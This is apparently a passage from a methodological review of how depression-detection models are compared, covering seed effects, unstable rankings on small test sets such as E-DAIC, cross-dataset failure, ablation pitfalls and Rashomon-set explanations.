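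*BanglishDepYT* (2026) compares two versions of a language model that looks for depression in Bengali social media comments, one of them with extra pretraining on similar text. When both were trained with ten random seeds, the version with extra pretraining scored higher on eight of them, and a paired test across the seeds gave p = 0.0013. Its advantage therefore did not depend on a lucky seed. But every run used the same 150 test comments, so the other version might still score higher on a different 150.

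### Ninety-six models on one test set

Ishikawa and Duke measured how much a ranking of classifiers depends on which people are tested. They built 96 fairly simple classifiers for E-DAIC by combining eight sets of inputs, two ways of summarising a person's turns and six learning algorithms. They ranked the classifiers once by cross-validation on the 219 people outside the official test set, and again on the 56 people in it.

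The model that ranked first in cross-validation came 20th on the official test, and the model that ranked first on the official test came 41st in cross-validation. No model was in the top three of both rankings. Ishikawa and Duke then drew 4,000 random samples of 56 people from the test set, allowing repeats within each sample, and ranked the models on each one. The official test's winner came first in only 32.3% of the samples, and the 95% range for its rank was first to 19th.

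A large difference between models' test scores probably means something, because the two rankings disagreed about the order of 25% of pairs, whereas unrelated rankings would disagree about half. The change of interviewer in the official test may also explain some of the disagreement. Neither point justifies claiming that a model is better because it came first by a narrow margin.

Choosing the best of many models also inflates its score. Suppose 96 models were each right about 70% of people in the long run and made independent errors. If all of them were tested on the same 56 people, we would expect the highest score to be about 85%. Real models share many errors, which makes the effect smaller, but reporting the best test score from many versions still tends to overstate that model's accuracy.

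### When the winner depends on the measure

Ishikawa and Duke also tested each of the 275 people with a model trained on the others, to avoid relying on one small test set. The inputs included the participant's words and a single probability of depression from gpt-oss-120b, a general-purpose language model that was given the whole conversation but had not been trained on these labels.

| Input | Macro-F1 | AUC | Depressed people found (of 86) | False alarms (of 189) |
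|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's words | 0.621 | 0.647 | 43 | 48 |
| Language model's probability | 0.686 | 0.825 | 58 | 51 |
| Both | 0.723 | 0.768 | 54 | 34 |

The macro-F1 of 0.723 is the highest that Ishikawa and Duke know of under this procedure, and it is a more cautious reference point than a score from the official test. But which version is better depends on the measure, and a screening service might reasonably prefer either. Adding the participant's words to the language model's probability removed 17 false alarms, but it also missed four more depressed people and ranked people less well, as the lower AUC shows.

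The combined model classified 13 more people correctly than the language model alone. The published totals do not show how many people the two models labelled differently, so a reader cannot apply the paired test to that difference.

A threshold can produce a much larger gap. Lin compared 880 "raters", each a combination of a language model, a wording of the request and a way of scoring the answer. Typical raters based on Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B had almost identical AUCs, 0.81 and 0.80. Among 100 people like the participants, of whom 30 would screen positive on the PHQ-8, the Qwen rater would flag 24 people and miss 14 of the 30. The Mistral rater would flag 80 and miss one. These figures imply accuracies of 78% and 48%, a gap of 30 points between models that rank people almost equally well. The gap arises because Mistral gives higher scores, which put more people over the threshold, so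 it can't be explained by which symptoms Qwen detects and Mistral misses.

### Near-perfect models on other datasets

A model's lead over another can be real on one dataset and disappear on others. Ishikawa and Duke rebuilt two published systems that score about 0.95 on their own data when no person appears in both the training and test sets. One uses text from the Chinese CMDC interviews, and the other combines sound and text from the Italian ANDROIDS interviews. The researchers then applied both systems without adjustment to other datasets, including PDCH, which contains 62 Chinese clinical consultations. The table gives macro-F1, with AUC in brackets.

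| Tested on | CMDC text model | ANDROIDS combined model | ANDROIDS sound branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMDC | – | 0.400 (0.630) | 0.647 (0.768) |
| ANDROIDS | 0.420 (0.468) | – | – |
| MODMA | 0.265 (0.672) | 0.265 (0.425) | 0.390 (0.482) |
| E-DAIC | 0.238 (0.579) | 0.238 (0.524) | 0.250 (0.518) |
| PDCH | 0.127 to 0.446 (0.422 to 0.564) | 0.503 (0.520) | 0.472 (0.625) |

The CMDC model has three scores on PDCH, one for each of three cutoffs for depression, and the table shows their range.

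Some of the macro-F1 scores make the failure look worse than it was. The 0.238 on E-DAIC is what a model would score by labelling all 275 people depressed, and the 0.400 on CMDC is what it would score by labelling all 78 not depressed. The models' outputs had apparently shifted to one side of the fixed threshold of 0.5. Such a shift doesn't affect AUC, and by that measure the ANDROIDS sound branch still ranked people in CMDC moderately well. Most of the other AUCs are close to chance.

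Language explains part of the drop in performance, since the ANDROIDS text branch uses an Italian encoder that is unlikely to work on Chinese. It doesn't explain why the CMDC model did so poorly on PDCH, which is also Chinese. That model may have learned patterns specific to CMDC, such as the age gap between its patients and controls. A model that scores 0.95 on CMDC may therefore beat one that scores 0.90 only because it is better at detecting age.

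### DEPOOL and the choice of speech encoder

Papers often test a new pooling method with only one speech encoder. Pooling combines the encoder's outputs into one list of numbers per person. *Speaker-Aware Temporal Aggregation Strategies on Segment Representations for Depression Detection* introduced DEPOOL, a benchmark released in July 2026, to check whether such results hold with other encoders. It tests every combination of six pooling methods and six encoders on two datasets, E-DAIC and MODMA, for a total of 72 runs.

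In 24 of the 72 runs, the trained model gave every test speaker the same label. These failures varied with the encoder at least as much as with the pooling method. Ten of the 12 runs with Wav2Vec2-Robust failed, but only one did with WavLM-Base-Plus. A researcher who tested only Wav2Vec2-Robust would conclude that hardly any pooling method works, and would miss that failures were rare with WavLM-Base-Plus.

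The best method also changed with the dataset. Plain averaging had the highest average F1 for the depressed class on E-DAIC (0.534), and a recurrent network had the highest on MODMA (0.811). These scores are upper bounds, because the researchers stopped each run when it did best on the test speakers. F1 is also a poor guide on MODMA, where half of the ten test speakers were patients. Labelling all ten as depressed gives an F1 of 0.667, which is higher than the 0.632 average of NetVLAD, a pooling method that averaged 73% accuracy.

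The researchers repeated some combinations with three random seeds, this time without using the test speakers to decide when to stop training. The table shows how many of the 23 E-DAIC test speakers each of two pooling methods labelled correctly with WavLM-Base-Plus.

| Seed | Recurrent network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 14 | 15 |
| 42 | 9 | 6 |
| 87 | 10 | 6 |

The Transformer wins with the first seed and loses with the other two. Labelling everyone "not depressed" would give 17 correct labels, and none of the six runs does that well, so this is a comparison between models that had learned very little.

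On MODMA, the recurrent network never failed in the original 72 runs, but in the repeats with WavLM-Base-Plus it gave everyone the same label with two of the three seeds. DEPOOL interprets this as sensitivity to the seed. But the original runs had also used one of those seeds, 42. Although the study was designed to separate causes, the repeats had fewer people to train on and a fairer stopping rule, and those two changes probably explain the failure with seed 42 better than the seed does.

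### What published comparisons leave out

Danylenko and Unold (2025), in *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning*, assessed 66 papers that predict PHQ-8 scores from DAIC-WOZ. In 54 of them (81.8%), the results came from a single training run, so the effect of the random seed is unknown. That effect was large in Sha and colleagues' experiment. Another problem is that the models in 28 papers (42.4%) received the interviewer's turns, and in 17 others it was unclear whether they did. Only five papers described their methods fully enough for someone else to rebuild the experiment.

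Of those five, the ones that reported test results had mean absolute errors between 3.66 and 5.42 points. The model with the lowest error received Ellie's prompts as input. If a model without the prompts has an error of 5, the difference may come from the interview script rather than a better network.

An error of about 5 can also mean that a model has learned almost nothing. Danylenko and Unold demonstrated this with a model of their own, which they evaluated with R²:

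R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − mean)²

R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a program that always outputs the average score of the people tested. When no person appeared in both the training and validation sets, the audio version of the model had an R² of −0.248 in validation and −0.058 on the test set, so it did worse than such a program. But its test error of 5.00 points was similar to the errors in three of the five papers whose models could be rebuilt.

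The comparison with the test group's average is slightly unfair, because nobody knows that average in advance. Predicting the training group's average gives a test R² of −0.100 and an error of 5.15, and the audio model did a little better than that. The version with both audio and text did worse, with an R² of −0.147. The model also judged single utterances of 10 to 30 seconds and used only about a quarter of the recorded time, so its failure is weak evidence of how much a full interview reveals about depression. When Danylenko and Unold let the same people appear in training and validation, the audio model's validation error fell from 4.98 to 3.60, while its error on new people rose. This subject leakage can make a model look better by nearly as much as the gap between the best and worst of the five papers.

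Even papers that name the same test set may not test on the same people. Kang and colleagues excluded ten DAIC-WOZ sessions with documented faults, and tested on 45 people instead of 47. If model A's 38 correct labels included both missing people, its accuracy on the other 45 would be 80.0%. If it had been wrong about both, its accuracy would be 84.4%. The difference between these two accuracies is as large as A's lead over B, even though the model is the same in both cases.

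### Several changes at once

Even if a lead survives these checks, its cause is unclear when the systems differ in more than one way, as most do. Moreno and colleagues observe that even studies of the same kind of recording differ in their features, algorithms and reported results. A new system may have a larger encoder, a new pooling method, cleaner transcripts and a better threshold, but its paper's title may mention only the pooling method.

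An ablation measures only what a part contributes when all the other parts are in place. Suppose a new system replaces an old one's encoder with a better one and its plain averaging with attention pooling, and a researcher tests all four combinations of encoder and pooling method.

| Macro-F1 | Plain averaging | Attention pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Old encoder | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| New encoder | 0.70 | 0.70 |

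The new system leads by 0.10. Removing only attention or restoring only the old encoder doesn't lower its score, so the two ablations would suggest that neither part matters, even if either one is enough to produce the lead. Occlusion can miss both cues in the same way when long pauses or flat pitch alone can raise a score.

If the parts work only together, ablation overstates their contributions instead. With 0.70 for the complete system and 0.60 for the other three combinations, removing either part lowers the score by 0.10, and the two losses add up to twice the lead. This also happens in practice. In Hu, Song and colleagues' results for BehavDep, the losses from four ablations add up to 19.8 percentage points, but the full model led the best earlier one by only 5.0, so the losses cannot be shares of the lead. Shapley values would credit each part of the hypothetical system with 0.05 whether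 the parts are substitutes or need each other, so the full table of combinations is more informative than any single figure per part.

An ablated version may also perform worse because the researchers chose its training settings for the complete model. Similarly, DEPOOL trained all its pooling methods with one procedure, so some may have failed because that procedure did not suit them rather than because they are bad methods.

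In Lin's experiment on depression ratings, the wording of the answer options shifted different language models by different amounts. This interaction accounted for 15.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 10.5% for stable differences between the participants. A researcher who found that digits worked better than letters for one model therefore could not assume that the same change would affect another model equally. Running the same Qwen model in compressed form with different software also changed a median of 21% of its decisions, though papers seldom treat such details as parts of the system.

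### Equal accuracy from different cues

Explaining a lead by a cue assumes that a model of a given design and accuracy relies on particular cues. Often it does not. Machine-learning researchers use the term Rashomon set for all the models whose error is within a small tolerance ε of the best:

R = { f : error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε }

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) studied such sets on five general datasets, including spoken letters and small photographs. They trained 100 networks at a time, varying only one source of randomness: the starting weights, the order of the training examples, or the units that training temporarily switches off. They then compared pairs of networks that gave the same answer for the same input, measuring how many of the highest-ranked features each pair shared.

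When networks with similar accuracy gave the same answer, an attribution method could credit different features. On the three datasets without images, the credited features generally overlapped least when the networks started from different weights. The networks also gave different answers. For up to about half the images in one set of photographs, at least two networks with accuracy within 3 points of the best disagreed on the label. Apicella and colleagues caution that different attributions do not prove different internal mechanisms, since an attribution method can itself be unstable.

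The type of model also affects the explanation. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models that gave identical labels on 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rank correlation between their SHAP values was below 0.5. The SHAP values of two tree-based models usually agreed, but those of a tree-based and a linear model often did not. A linear model cannot represent an effect that depends on two features together, so it divides credit among the features differently. However, the models had to match only in their yes/no labels, and SHAP divides up the score behind the label. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from differences in those scores.

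These datasets contain no depression interviews, but the problem is directly relevant to the cue rankings for DAIC-WOZ. Lyberatos and colleagues explained decision trees, and Samanta explained a logistic regression. The difference in model type could produce their different lists of cues even if both had used the same features. Small datasets probably worsen the problem, because many combinations of correlated cues can fit 107 training interviews about equally well.

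Lin's raters judged depression differently even when their accuracy was similar. Two randomly chosen raters with AUCs of at least 0.70 made opposite screening decisions for 40% of participants. Most of this disagreement came from their different thresholds. But when each rater had to select the same number of people, pairs still disagreed on 18% of participants, so they were ranking different people as the most depressed.

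*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) concludes that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of a set of equally good models. Suppose model A beats model B, and a faithful attribution shows that A relies on pauses. If A is retrained with another seed and is just as accurate but relies on pitch instead, then the reliance on pauses does not explain why A's design is better.

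### A comparison that could support a causal claim

To test whether model A beats model B because A uses the length of pauses, a researcher should make the models identical except for their access to pause length. For example, B could receive the same recordings with every pause set to one standard length, while keeping A's encoder, predictor and number of tuning attempts. Standardising the pauses might leave audible joins, so A's recordings should contain similar edits that preserve the original pause lengths.

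To compare two models fairly, researchers should train both on the same people with the same seeds, and set their thresholds by the same rule on people outside the test set. Li and colleagues came close to this standard in *ParaCalib*. They retrained earlier models with the same participant split, preprocessing and model-selection procedure, and repeated the DAIC-WOZ runs with five matched seeds. This is much fairer than comparing scores copied from different papers, but it still compares whole systems, so it cannot show which part of a model produced its lead.

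Repeating the comparison with several encoders would show whether the effect of pauses depends on the encoder. DEPOOL and Lin ran similar checks on other design choices. Cross-validation would let every person in a small dataset be tested once. Even then, if two models disagreed on 17% of the 275 people in E-DAIC, one would need to classify 15 more people correctly than the other (5.5 percentage points) for the difference to pass the paired test. Publishing the models' predictions for each person would let others run this test.

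A second experiment should change the cue in the trained models' inputs. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that researchers must use such stress tests, not accuracy on held-out data, to choose between models that predict equally well. Suppose A leads an existing competitor by 6 points on ordinary recordings. If swapping pause lengths between participants eliminates the lead, while swapping another feature such as loudness leaves it at 6, then pauses account for the lead. If both swaps reduce it equally, A may just be more sensitive to unnatural recordings. Ishikawa and Duke found that text scores rise sharply when the same person talks about symptoms, so the equivalent test for a text model would compare its lead on passages about symptoms with its lead on passages about other subjects.

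The researcher should also fix the hypothesis and the analysis before seeing the results. Lin registered the analysis code in advance and later applied the locked procedure once to 86 new interviews. Five of the six testable predictions held, but the interviews came from the same laboratory and followed the same protocol. A claim about pauses would also need recordings with another interviewer, since pause length depends partly on how long the interviewer waits before speaking.
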